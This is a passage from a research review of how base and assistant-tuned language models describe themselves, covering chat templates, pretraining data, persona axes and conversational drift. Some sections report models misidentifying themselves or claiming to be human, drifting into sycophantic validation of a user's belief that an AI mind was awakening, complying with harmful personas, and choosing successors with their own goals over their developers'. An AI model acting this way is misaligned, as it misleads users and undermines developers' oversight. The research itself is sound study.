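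None of these benchmarks measures whether the assistant describes itself correctly, so a prompted model could do well on MT-Bench and still tell a user that it is a person. When Zhao and colleagues removed URIAL's whole preamble, which contains its only mention of an AI, MT-Bench scores hardly changed. The examples accounted for nearly all of the prompt's effect, and the questions in them added little. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 on the first turn when it saw only the example answers and 6.99 when it saw the questions too.

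Lin and colleagues' scoring may even reward that a little. They instruct the judge to give the top engagement score to an answer that is "human-like in its tone" and the lowest to one that is "robotic or boring".

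## How often base and assistant-tuned models call themselves an AI

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) counted how often base models and their assistant-tuned versions add AI disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI".

A model can describe itself by calling itself an AI, disclaiming human traits, or naming a product. Suppose a user asks an assistant how its weekend was. "Busy, even for an AI" calls the speaker an AI but disclaims nothing. "I don't have weekends or feelings" is a disclaimer that doesn't mention AI. "I'm ChatGPT" names a product, wrongly if the model is DeepSeek. A model can get one of these right and another wrong, so the rate of one is a poor guide to the others. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow covered claims to be human, which a model can also avoid by not talking about itself at all.

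### Eight pairs of models

Maczan tested eight base models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, along with their tuned versions. The base models got each prompt as plain text, and the tuned models got it both as plain text and inside their chat template. Comparing the tuned models' two sets of answers shows the effect of the template, and comparing base and tuned models on plain text shows the effect of the tuned weights.

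Each model answered 40 prompts ten times in each condition, for a total of 9,600 answers. Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself, for example by describing "what is happening computationally" as it wrote. Another ten were unusual, such as a request to explain itself to aliens who have no concept of software or humans. Ten let the model write anything, and the last ten asked for ordinary facts, such as how a combustion engine works.

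Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer and whether it claimed felt experience ("I feel", "I wonder"), and rated how strongly it referred to the speaker on a scale from 0 to 2. Maczan also labeled 87 answers by hand and agreed with the judge almost perfectly on disclaimers, but acknowledges that this agreement was easy to reach because stock phrases are easy to spot.

| Measure | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
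|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclaimers, self-reference prompts | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of felt experience, self-reference prompts | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference score, self-reference prompts | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Self-reference score, unusual prompts | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.58 |
| Self-reference score, free writing | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

On factual questions, such as how an engine works, self-reference scores were close to zero in all three conditions, with or without post-training.

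The template made disclaimers more common and claims of experience less common in all eight tuned models. Asked what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B with the template answered that, as a large language model, it had no feelings. Without the template, it described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" and added, "They call me AI." A count of disclaimers could miss this answer, even though the speaker clearly presents itself as an AI. The figures of 36% for tuned models and 12% for base models may therefore understate how often they call themselves an AI without the template.

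### Dividing the gap between weights and template

The rate of disclaimers rises by 41 percentage points from the base models to the tuned models with their template. Switching to the tuned weights adds 24 points, and using the template adds the other 17. So post-training makes models more likely to disclaim even in plain text, but a good part of the increase appears only when the format marks an assistant's turn.

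The split between weights and template depends on which is changed first. Maczan changed the weights first, then added the template, and never tested a base model with the template. If base models with the template disclaimed 20% of the time, adding the template first would attribute 8 of the 41 points to the template and 33 to the weights, instead of 17 and 24. Without that measurement, the 24 and 17 apply only to the order Maczan used and are not a general division between training and format.

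The template's share of the rise in self-reference scores also depends on the prompt. It is about half when the prompt asks about the speaker, about 80% on the unusual prompts, and over 90% in free writing. Without the template, tuned models rarely mention themselves unless the prompt steers them towards it. One free-writing prompt is "There is no user request. Generate." In plain text, almost anything could follow it, but inside the template it is a message to an assistant, and a natural reply is for the assistant to talk about itself.

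Claims of felt experience follow a different pattern. Changing the weights raises their rate by 9.5 points and adding the template lowers it by 14, so the tuned models have the highest rate without the template and the lowest with it. The high rate is likely because tuned models produce more statements about themselves than base models do, and a smaller share of those statements are denials when the template is absent.

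Šekrst made a similar comparison with one small model, OLMo 2 1B, and found a very different split between the effects of the tuned weights and the chat template. She counted first-person AI references, such as "I am an AI" and "I'm just a machine", which are closer to calling oneself an AI than Maczan's disclaimers. They appeared in 1.8% of the base model's answers, 5.2% of the tuned model's answers in plain text, and 33.8% of its answers with the chat template. Tuning the weights accounts for about 3 points of the 32-point gap between the first and last figures, and adding the template accounts for about 29.

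The difference in method could explain much of this. Šekrst asked questions about inner life, such as "Are you in pain right now?", which a model can answer without saying what it is. Some of her prompts weren't addressed to the model, and she limited answers to 60 tokens, while Maczan allowed 500. Asking what is happening "computationally" implies that the respondent is a machine, so a tuned model may not need the template to identify itself as one.

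The two studies do agree about claims of experience. When Šekrst questioned the tuned model directly, it affirmed an inner life in 8% of its answers with the template. Without the template it did so in 32%, close to the base model's 30%. Even with the template, the model didn't speak as a consistent character. When she asked the tuned model for a diary entry "as yourself", 24 of its 25 entries described a human day, with walks by the river or a jog through the park.

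Maczan also looked for the disclaiming tendency inside three of the tuned models. For each model, Maczan calculated a "disclaimer direction" by taking the average internal activity while the model was disclaiming and subtracting the average while it was not. Adding this direction as the model wrote without the template raised disclaimers to about the level the template produces, or higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rate rose from 33% to 53%. Subtracting the direction with the template on lowered Llama's rate from 52% to 25%. A random change of the same size had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but it reduced Qwen's disclaimers by 25 points, more than subtracting the disclaimer direction did, so the result is less convincing for Qwen.

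### The missing prompted base model

Maczan's study gave the base models no dialogue prompt, which is a more serious limitation for judging whether a prompt can replace post-training. A base model that receives "What does it feel like to be you?" as plain text has no indication that an AI is about to answer. In the terms of the earlier Bayesian example, the 12% reflects the speakers' starting weights, before any transcript has made an assistant more likely, so it does not measure how often a prompted base model would call itself an AI.

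A full version of the experiment would have six conditions. The table shows Maczan's disclaimer rates for the three that the study includes.

| Weights | No prompt | Dialogue prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12% | not measured | not measured |
| Assistant-tuned | 36% | not measured | 53% |

The dialogue-prompt column matters most. Comparing a prompted base model with a tuned model in its template would show how close prompting comes to an ordinary assistant. Giving the tuned model the same dialogue prompt would show what the tuned weights add when both models have the same information about who is speaking. Most of Maczan's gap would come from the missing prompt if the prompted base model disclaimed 45% of the time, and from the missing training if it stayed near 12%.

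The result would also depend on the dialogue prompt. A base model given Gopher's prompt might copy the sample answer about being a large language model, so researchers would need to test the prompt with and without that answer.

Base models are harder to test with a chat template. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared 67 base models with their post-trained versions on a questionnaire about feelings and character. In a pilot on one base model, about 5% of answers were usable with the chat template, compared with about 50% with plain text. They therefore restricted the base models to the numbers on the answer scale, which made every answer usable, and gave the post-trained models their usual templates. They note that their comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of the format.

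Their results also do not fully fit the idea that post-training teaches models to deny an inner life. Post-training raised agreement with warm statements, such as "even little things can make me happy", in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with statements about distress or loss of control hardly changed on average. By contrast, Maczan's tuned models with the template almost never claimed to feel anything. This difference may be partly due to the question format, since a model that has to choose a number has less opportunity to add "as an AI, I don't have feelings".

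*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, came closer to the missing condition by putting pretrained models into a dialogue format. Šekrst cites it for the finding that models trained with human feedback endorse claims to be conscious more strongly than models without it. This also doesn't show how often base models call themselves an AI, because a base model that claims to be conscious may be simulating either an AI with feelings or an ordinary person.

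One of the formats in Šekrst's experiments uses a very short prompt to assign a role. The OLMo 2 base model had to continue "In the story, the chatbot was asked:", followed by a question and the words "It answered:". Across all the training checkpoints she tested, this format accounted for 74% of the model's 765 first-person AI references. That works out to about 7% of its answers in this format, compared with 0.8% when the same questions came in a plain question-and-answer format. A few words of description therefore made the base model about nine times as likely to speak explicitly as an AI. Some of the other 93% of answers may also have been in the chatbot's voice, because a fictional chatbot can just answer "Yes" without mentioning that it is an AI.

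She also tested whether a base model that has already called itself an AI would then deny having feelings. She prompted it with "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. The base model gave "access" 96% and "feelings" 0.1%. In ordinary English, people write "I don't have access" far more often than "I don't have feelings", and the reference to AI did little to shift the model's predictions from that pattern. After supervised fine-tuning, "feelings" rose to 25% and "access" fell to 24%. A dialogue prompt might therefore get a base model to call itself an AI but not to deny having feelings. The prompt would probably need to include examples of those denials to produce them.

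### Chatbot text in pretraining data

How often a prompted base model calls itself an AI would also depend on when its developers collected the training text, because conversations with AI assistants were rare online before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Šekrst searched for typical phrases in four collections of training text. The table shows occurrences per billion tokens in three of them: the Pile, a 2020 collection used to train the Pythia models; Dolma, a newer collection similar to what OLMo 2 trained on; and the example dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2.

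| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Fine-tuning dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 |

The base models' behavior broadly matches these counts. Only 62 of Pythia-410M's 42,500 continuations contained anything resembling a first-person claim to be an AI. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. The speaker was usually a person who fitted the context, such as someone being interviewed. The OLMo 2 base model did sometimes speak as an AI, mostly in the chatbot story.

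Šekrst had expected the base model to learn the standard disclaimers from the chatbot text in Dolma, but the probability of "feelings" stayed low throughout four trillion tokens of training. A few hundred examples of "as an AI language model" in such a large dataset were apparently enough for the model to write a chatbot character in a story, but not to make an AI its default speaker. The amount of chatbot text in the data may matter more than its mere presence. Both models are very small, and a larger one might learn more from rare examples.

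Some developers now deliberately train base models on much denser assistant text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes midtraining, a stage between the main pretraining and post-training. Of its 100 billion tokens, 1.1% came from Tülu 3, a set of instruction dialogues, and 5% from Flan, an older instruction collection. Another 8% or so were worked-out reasoning, some of it written by other companies' models, including Google's Gemini. The developers included the instruction and reasoning data to prepare the model for post-training, but they still call the result a base model.

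The dialogues in Šekrst's table are a version of the same Tülu 3 set. If the midtraining data contains "as an AI language model" at the same rate as these dialogues, the Olmo 3 base model was trained on the phrase about 2,900 times in that stage. That would be roughly four times as often as the phrase appears in all 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma, and these occurrences would come near the end of training. Olmo 3's base model may therefore call itself an AI much more readily than OLMo 2's did. A simple test would be to ask the model what it is, both before and after midtraining.

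Filtering can have a similar effect even when the data contains no dialogues. Olmo 3's developers trained a classifier to rate the quality of web pages, and its examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations. They discarded pages with low ratings and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Pages that read like a chatbot's answers were probably more likely to stay in the data, even if a person wrote them.

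Maczan's study also blurs the boundary between base and assistant-tuned models, because three of its eight base models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Liu and colleagues found that these models answer questions without a template, and note that pretraining for the related Qwen2.5-Math models included question-and-answer pairs from chat data. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also describes the Qwen2.5 base models as strong at following instructions. Results for each family would show whether Qwen's base models disclaim more often than the others. If they do, the 12% average overstates the rate for a model trained only on ordinary text.

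One response is to use an older model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, because newer ones such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on other models' output. It compares davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which scientists value because it predates the atomic tests that contaminated the air. An older model is better for finding out what text prediction and a prompt can do without any example of a real assistant.

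### Changing how much a base model reads about AI

Comparing old and new base models can't isolate the effect of chatbot text, because the models also differ in size, data quality and many other ways. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text differed only in its content about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text without documents that discussed AI or featured sinister machines, which were about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

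Tice and colleagues then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model chose whether to design a successor that shared its developers' goals or its own. Maczan's study did not test prompted base models. Tice and colleagues did, but they measured the models' choices, not how the models described themselves.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it slightly, to 51%. On a separate set of scenarios with no matching synthetic documents, the documents about well-behaved AI still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AI made no difference.

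The character a base model produces for the words "AI assistant" therefore depends on what it has read. This is good evidence for the claim, discussed with the HHH prompt, that a base model fills in an underspecified assistant from its training data. It is also relevant to evhub's objection that post-training would "massively" outweigh this effect. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had read about well-behaved AI. However, the post-trained model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so post-training doesn't simply preserve the effect of pretraining. Companies' post-training is also usually more extensive than this experiment's.

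Researchers could use the same four models to test whether pretraining on text about AI makes a base model more likely to call itself an AI. The prompt would have to omit the statement that the model is an AI. It might instead contain a few sample conversations with an unnamed assistant, followed by a question asking the model what it is. If the claim comes from pretraining text, the model trained on little text about AI should make it least often. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so the test would not require new pretraining.

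### Naming the right model

More chatbot text in the pretraining data may make a base model more likely to call itself an AI, but the model can't learn its own name this way. Developers collect the data before they release the model, when little or nothing about it exists online. The data does contain a lot about earlier assistants, so the name of a famous one is a reasonable guess.

Even tuned models often fail to identify themselves correctly. *CAPTA* (2026) reports that when 25 models were each asked "What model are you?" ten times, only 8% of the 250 answers named the exact model. Another 56.4% were partly right, usually giving only the developer or the model family. Four Qwen models, for example, answered just "Qwen" in 39 of 40 cases. The remaining 35.6% were wrong. According to *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), DeepSeek calls itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, correctly identifying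 itself as an AI but naming the wrong one.

When *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, the models that named the wrong developer mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They may have inferred their identity from the assistants that appear most often in their training text, or their developers may have trained them directly on answers from those companies' assistants. The names alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

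Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested whether models that misidentify themselves are copies of other models. They asked 27 models up to 77 questions about their identity, stopping at the first confused answer, and 7 of the models gave one. They then compared the models' writing, including how often each used different parts of speech. The confused models wrote differently from one another, so Li and colleagues concluded that the false claims were hallucinations and not signs of copying. The differences are evidence against one company selling another's model under a new name. But they don't rule out training on another model's output, because a model can learn to say "I was created by OpenAI" from ChatGPT transcripts and still have its own style.

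Post-training can fix the problem if developers address it. The Chinese company iFlytek faced accusations of rebranding ChatGPT after its Spark model appeared to say that OpenAI had made it. The company blamed overlapping training data. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every identity question with the same statement of its name and developer. Four tuned models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also gave their family and developer when asked 500 times each, but not details such as their size.

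A prompt can also set the name a model gives itself, even overriding what it learned in post-training. *Contagious Fingerprints* describes a system prompt that made every model tested claim to be a different model. Similar instructions usually worked in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, although some models occasionally contradicted them with answers such as "I am an AI model trained by Mistral AI, not Meta AI".

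The name is probably the easiest part of a base model's self-description to supply in a prompt, as DeepMind did by calling its assistant Gopher. If the prompt gives no name, a recent base model that correctly calls itself an AI may well also say that it is ChatGPT.

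## The assistant persona inside base models, and drift after tuning

What a model writes about itself doesn't reveal whether base models contain something like the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues looked for it in the models' activations, the thousands of numbers a network computes for each token at each layer. They found that base and tuned models represent the differences between characters in much the same way. But when they shifted base models' activations towards a tuned model's Assistant, the models mostly wrote as helpful humans. They also found that tuned models can drift away from the Assistant during an ordinary conversation.

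### Finding the Assistant in the activations

Lu and colleagues started with three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another model, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, including one about how the role views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They collected another 1,200 from each model with no role assigned, using either no system prompt or one such as "Respond as yourself".

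A judge model removed the answers that didn't take on the role and sorted the rest into full role-play, where the answer never mentions being an AI, and partial role-play, where an AI shows some traits of the role. For each role and degree of role-play, the researchers averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, which produced one vector, or list of numbers. Averaging over so many questions removes most of what is specific to each topic and leaves mainly the character.

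To see how the characters differ, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters like bards, tricksters and ghosts to ones like evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The usual Assistant was almost at the consultants' end, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

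This suggested a simpler definition. The Assistant Axis is the Assistant's average activation minus the average of the N roles that the model fully played:

v = a_Assistant − (1/N) Σ rᵢ.

In an invented example with three roles and only three numbers per vector, the calculation looks like this.

| Speaker | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Consultant | 6 | 3 | 4 |
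| Pirate | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Ghost | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average of the three roles | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Assistant minus average | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The axis here points along the first number, so the consultant is close to the Assistant and the ghost is far away. The third number cancels out because the Assistant and all the roles share it. If post-training adds the same thing to every character a model plays, the axis won't include it.

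*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of text from Gemma 3 4B, a small tuned model: its usual answers as the Assistant, its answers as characters such as a janitor or a dog, and stories it wrote. The study split the model's activations into features, which are directions that often match a recognizable concept. Depending on the layer, the Assistant shared 24 to 44 of the selected features with the role-played characters but only 1 to 7 with the stories. So a tuned model playing a pirate is probably still partly the Assistant, and subtracting the pirate's activations from the Assistant's would also remove some of what post-training added.

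### The same directions before tuning

Lu and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, both of which Google has released. They ran the tuned model's answers through the base model, recorded its activations and repeated the analysis. The first three main directions in the base model had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those in the tuned model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. In both versions, the bohemian and the bard were near one end of the first direction, and the engineer and the Assistant's answers were near the other.

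This is good evidence that Gemma learned its map of characters in pretraining and that post-training changed the map very little. But the base model only processed these answers and didn't generate them, so its ability to distinguish a consultant's prose from a bard's doesn't show how readily it would write as the Assistant or how long it would keep doing so.

Lu and colleagues also report that each role's vector had a similarity above 0.99 between the two versions. This figure may be less informative than the others, though it sounds more impressive, because average activations usually have a large part in common whatever the text. Unless the researchers subtracted that shared part first, even quite different roles would have similar vectors.

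In its summary of the research, Anthropic writes that the axes from the base versions of "some of these models" looked very similar to those from the tuned versions, but the published comparison covers only Gemma. In the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, the main direction didn't clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest, and the Assistant was not at either end, so the Assistant's difference from other characters is not the largest one in every model.

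In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested the link in reverse, taking directions from a base model and applying them to its tuned version. They used Olmo 3 7B and four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Since base models don't reliably follow system prompts, the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a story in which, for example, Alex finds a neighbor's wallet. To get the direction for evil, they subtracted the average activations for a harmless Alex from those for an evil one, and they did the same for the other traits.

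Usable trait directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humor was still weak at the end. Directions from the base model also pushed the fully tuned model towards the same traits, so the tuned model still used directions that existed before post-training. Marks and colleagues cite similar evidence that features found in a base model usually carry over to its tuned version.

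However, none of Alex's four traits is the Assistant. A base model has no usual speaker whose answers researchers could average, so Lu and colleagues had to take the axis from tuned models.

### Steering base models towards the Assistant

To find out what the axis represents in a base model, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding a multiple of the axis to the activations during generation. They took the axis for each base model from its own tuned version. Each model completed three openings about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to") and two about character ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am"). The researchers generated 400 completions of up to 512 tokens for each opening at each steering strength, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into categories.

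As the researchers steered further towards the Assistant, the speakers increasingly had supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Religious and spiritual purposes became much less common in both models. Gemma's speakers less often called themselves outgoing or anxious, and Llama's less often called themselves creative or curious.

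The kind of helper depended on the steering direction. Steering Gemma along its main direction instead of the axis produced more speakers with business and legal jobs and fewer with mental-health jobs. Religious purposes declined again.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful, harmless human characters already present in base models, and that post-training adds other associations, "such as being an AI".

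### Does the link to being an AI come later?

The way the researchers built the axis partly supports this conclusion. The Assistant's answers could mention being an AI, while the judge had checked that answers from the fully played roles did not. If the base models already connected this direction with AI, steering along it should have produced more AI speakers.

But the experiment was unlikely to reveal many such speakers. People write "My job is to" on company websites and "I would describe myself as" in dating profiles, and neither opening suggests that a machine is speaking. If the speaker were an AI in 1 in 1,000 unsteered completions, and steering multiplied those odds by 20, the speaker would still be an AI in only about 2% of steered completions, or 8 out of 400. The experiment could therefore find few AI speakers even if the link were strong.

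The categories would also have hidden an increase in AI speakers. The ten purpose categories include religious roles, medicine and service work, but none is for AI or software, so the judge would have had to put an AI assistant under "other" or in another category that fit poorly. The researchers chose the categories after summarizing the completions, so they would probably have noticed if AI speakers had been common. The lack of an AI category therefore suggests that such speakers were rare, but it doesn't show whether steering made them more common.

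Even in a tuned model, the axis may have more to do with giving advice than with being an AI. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes axes extracted from Qwen3-32B in 30 languages other than English. When the researchers broke each axis down into directions associated with single words, the first word chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the languages. The axes' similarity to the English one averaged 0.743 but was only 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so random noise probably explains little of that gap. If one tuned model has different Assistant directions in different languages, a base model could have its own direction for AI assistants that the tuned model's axis mostly doesn't capture.

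*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to find such a direction by training. The author froze the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base and trained small vectors to add to its activations, using between 100 and 20,000 example dialogues. With these vectors, the model consistently referred to itself as an AI assistant. The vectors contain at most about 276,000 numbers, compared with the model's 4 billion weights, so the author argues that the base model must already have represented how an assistant behaves.

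That argument is reasonable for the assistant's general behavior but weaker for its claim to be an AI. The dialogues came from the Tülu 3 set, where "as an AI language model" is a common phrase, so training on them could have put the claim into the vectors. Qwen's base models were probably also pretrained on a lot of chatbot text. The author doesn't report how often the model called itself an AI, with or without the vectors.

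Much of the Assistant's manner seems to come from human characters, whose traits still appear after tuning. Marks and colleagues quote a Claude Sonnet 4.5 response that explains a craving for sugar in terms of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", much as the prompted Gopher produced the claim that "we're descended from" dinosaurs. But they also report that tuned models reuse what they learned in pretraining about nonhuman speakers, including chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa. It is still unclear when the Assistant becomes linked to AI, and this may depend on how much text about chatbots the base model was trained on. An opening such as "I am the assistant on this website. My job is to" would test the link better, because the speaker could be either a person or a program.

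### Drift during ordinary conversations

A model's position on the axis can still change after post-training. Lu and colleagues tested the three tuned models, without a system prompt, in conversations of up to 15 turns with other models playing the user. For each pairing of a tuned model and a simulated user, they ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems that people take to a therapist, and the nature of AI. They averaged the activations over each reply and measured where that average fell on the axis.

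The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding. They mostly did so in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted when users asked for particular creative voices. All three models moved well away from the Assistant in therapy-like conversations and conversations about AI. This happened with each of the three models used to play the user. Llama drifted most in the conversations about AI.

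In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening an AI mind. Qwen was cautious at first, saying "I am not aware in the way you are". By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen had moved far from the Assistant's end of the axis and was calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

Distance from the Assistant doesn't always lead to harm. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. Across the three models, the correlation between the first reply's position and the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in that rate. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the Assistant's end were very rarely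 followed by harmful ones.

Danilov and colleagues found a similar drift in smaller tuned models. When users expressed strong emotions, the Assistant sometimes began to behave theatrically, entering what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, a state normally associated with role-play and stories. Gemma 3 4B entered it immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B did so over several turns.

The stability in coding may not last in much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organizations in long coding-agent sessions. Some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. A single reminder of the persona largely restored the intended manner. However, the models were continuing transcripts that other models had produced, so some of the apparent drift may have been imitation. How much each model drifts in its own sessions remains untested.

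The other speaker can also change a tuned model's style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had tuned models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation ended in a style characteristic of that model. Two different models could each shift the other's style towards their own, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, for example making them comment more on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

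### How much the latest message matters

The persona could drift because it wears away as a conversation gets longer, or because some messages call for a different kind of speaker. Lu and colleagues predicted each reply's position from the meaning of the user's preceding message, and the predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away.

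The message hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² = 0.10). This result and the first can both be true. Suppose messages about emotional problems always put a model at position 2 and coding questions always put it at 8. In a conversation that stays on emotional problems, the model remains at 2, and the only changes between turns are random noise. The message then completely determines the position but hardly helps predict the change.

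Much of the "drift" may therefore come from the model responding to changes in the user's messages. If so, the persona should return when the user goes back to ordinary subjects. Lu and colleagues saw this when they told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. It moved away from the Assistant and gave unethical advice, but moved back after several requests for ordinary explanations. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs.

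The result doesn't rule out gradual drift, because each message also depends on the conversation before it. A user who has received ten sympathetic replies writes a different eleventh message than one who hasn't. Sending the same message early in some conversations and late in others would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the conversation before it.

### Human names and birthplaces

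Lu and colleagues also steered tuned models directly away from the Assistant. They chose 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models usually combine with being an AI, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" The table shows some of Qwen's answers.

| Role and question | No steering | Steered away from the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Economist, where it came from | Developed in China by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab | Born in São Paulo |
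| Debugger, its name | Qwen | Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience |
| Secretary, its name | Qwen | Evelyn Carter |
| Mentor, where it came from | Created by a team at Alibaba Cloud | Born in a small town in Alabama |

Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities and Llama took on both kinds equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama switched to mystical, poetic prose, and Qwen did too under extreme steering. Llama sometimes claimed a human name even without steering. When asked its name while playing a planner, it answered "Ethan Thompson", although it tended to say that it was role-playing when asked directly.

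These answers resemble what the base models produced when steered in the opposite direction, towards the Assistant, when they also described people with jobs and life stories. A model can evidently still speak as a human after post-training, and it may stop claiming to be an AI as it moves away from its usual persona. But every question followed an instruction to play a role, so the experiment doesn't show that steering alone would make a model claim a birthplace.

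### How loosely post-training ties a model to its persona

Lu and colleagues conclude from the drift and steering results that post-training moves a model to a particular region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. This fits with their finding that models gave harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases when prompts assigned them a harmful persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they got the same questions without the persona.

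The researchers could hold the models closer to the Assistant with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If h is the activation, v the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the minimum, the program replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. With a minimum of 5 and a position of 3, the program adds 2v and brings the position back to 5. It leaves any position above 5 alone. Applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, this reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. Both models still had the behavior of a more careful assistant available, but their post-training didn't reliably keep them to it.

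"Loosely" is a judgment about these three models. None was a frontier model, and none reasoned step by step before answering, because Lu and colleagues had switched off Qwen's thinking mode. The judgment also isn't based on a comparison with base models, so a tuned model that drifts when a user is distressed may still hold its persona far better than a base model with a good prompt.

### No drift measurements for prompted base models

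No published study appears to measure persona drift in a prompted base model over a long conversation. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment by Kenneth Li and others in which the tuned chat version of Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation. The retests of URIAL found a large drop in quality on the second turn but did not cover later turns.

The LessWrong experiment comes closest. With one of its better sets of vectors, Qwen3-4B-Base usually lasted six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's turns itself, or fewer if the requests were repetitive. That is a failure of the dialogue format, and the author deliberately left out the stop sequence that would have hidden it. The vectors had been trained on dialogues, so the result doesn't show how long a prompt alone would keep the dialogue going.

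Researchers already have much of what they need to measure this properly. Base Gemma 2 27B sorts characters almost exactly as its tuned version does, so they could give it a dialogue prompt, repeat the 15-turn conversations and track its position on the same axis. Gemma 2 can read only 8,192 tokens at once, so a prompt as short as Gopher's would suit it better than Anthropic's fourteen conversations. Researchers would also have to ask the model what it is every few turns, because a kind human therapist might score about as well on this axis as an AI assistant, and the position alone would not show that the model had switched from assistant to therapist.

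## Whether a model treats the assistant's words as its own

A base model can write "I am an AI" as easily as "I am a pirate". Either way it predicts a line for a character, and on the simulator view neither character is the model itself. But in a chat, the user's words come from outside, whereas the model generates the assistant's words, which then become part of the text it continues. Researchers call text on-policy if the model generated it in its current role, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else.

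*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models respond differently to the two. Tuned models did, but base models showed almost no difference. This could mean that post-training changes more than the assistant's character, although simpler explanations are possible.

### Confidence in the next token

G. and Lindsey mostly did not ask the models who had written a text. They measured how sure a model was of the next token, using entropy:

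H = −Σ p_v ln p_v.

Here p_v is the probability the model gives to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. In an invented example, a model has to complete "The food I've chosen is" with one of four words.
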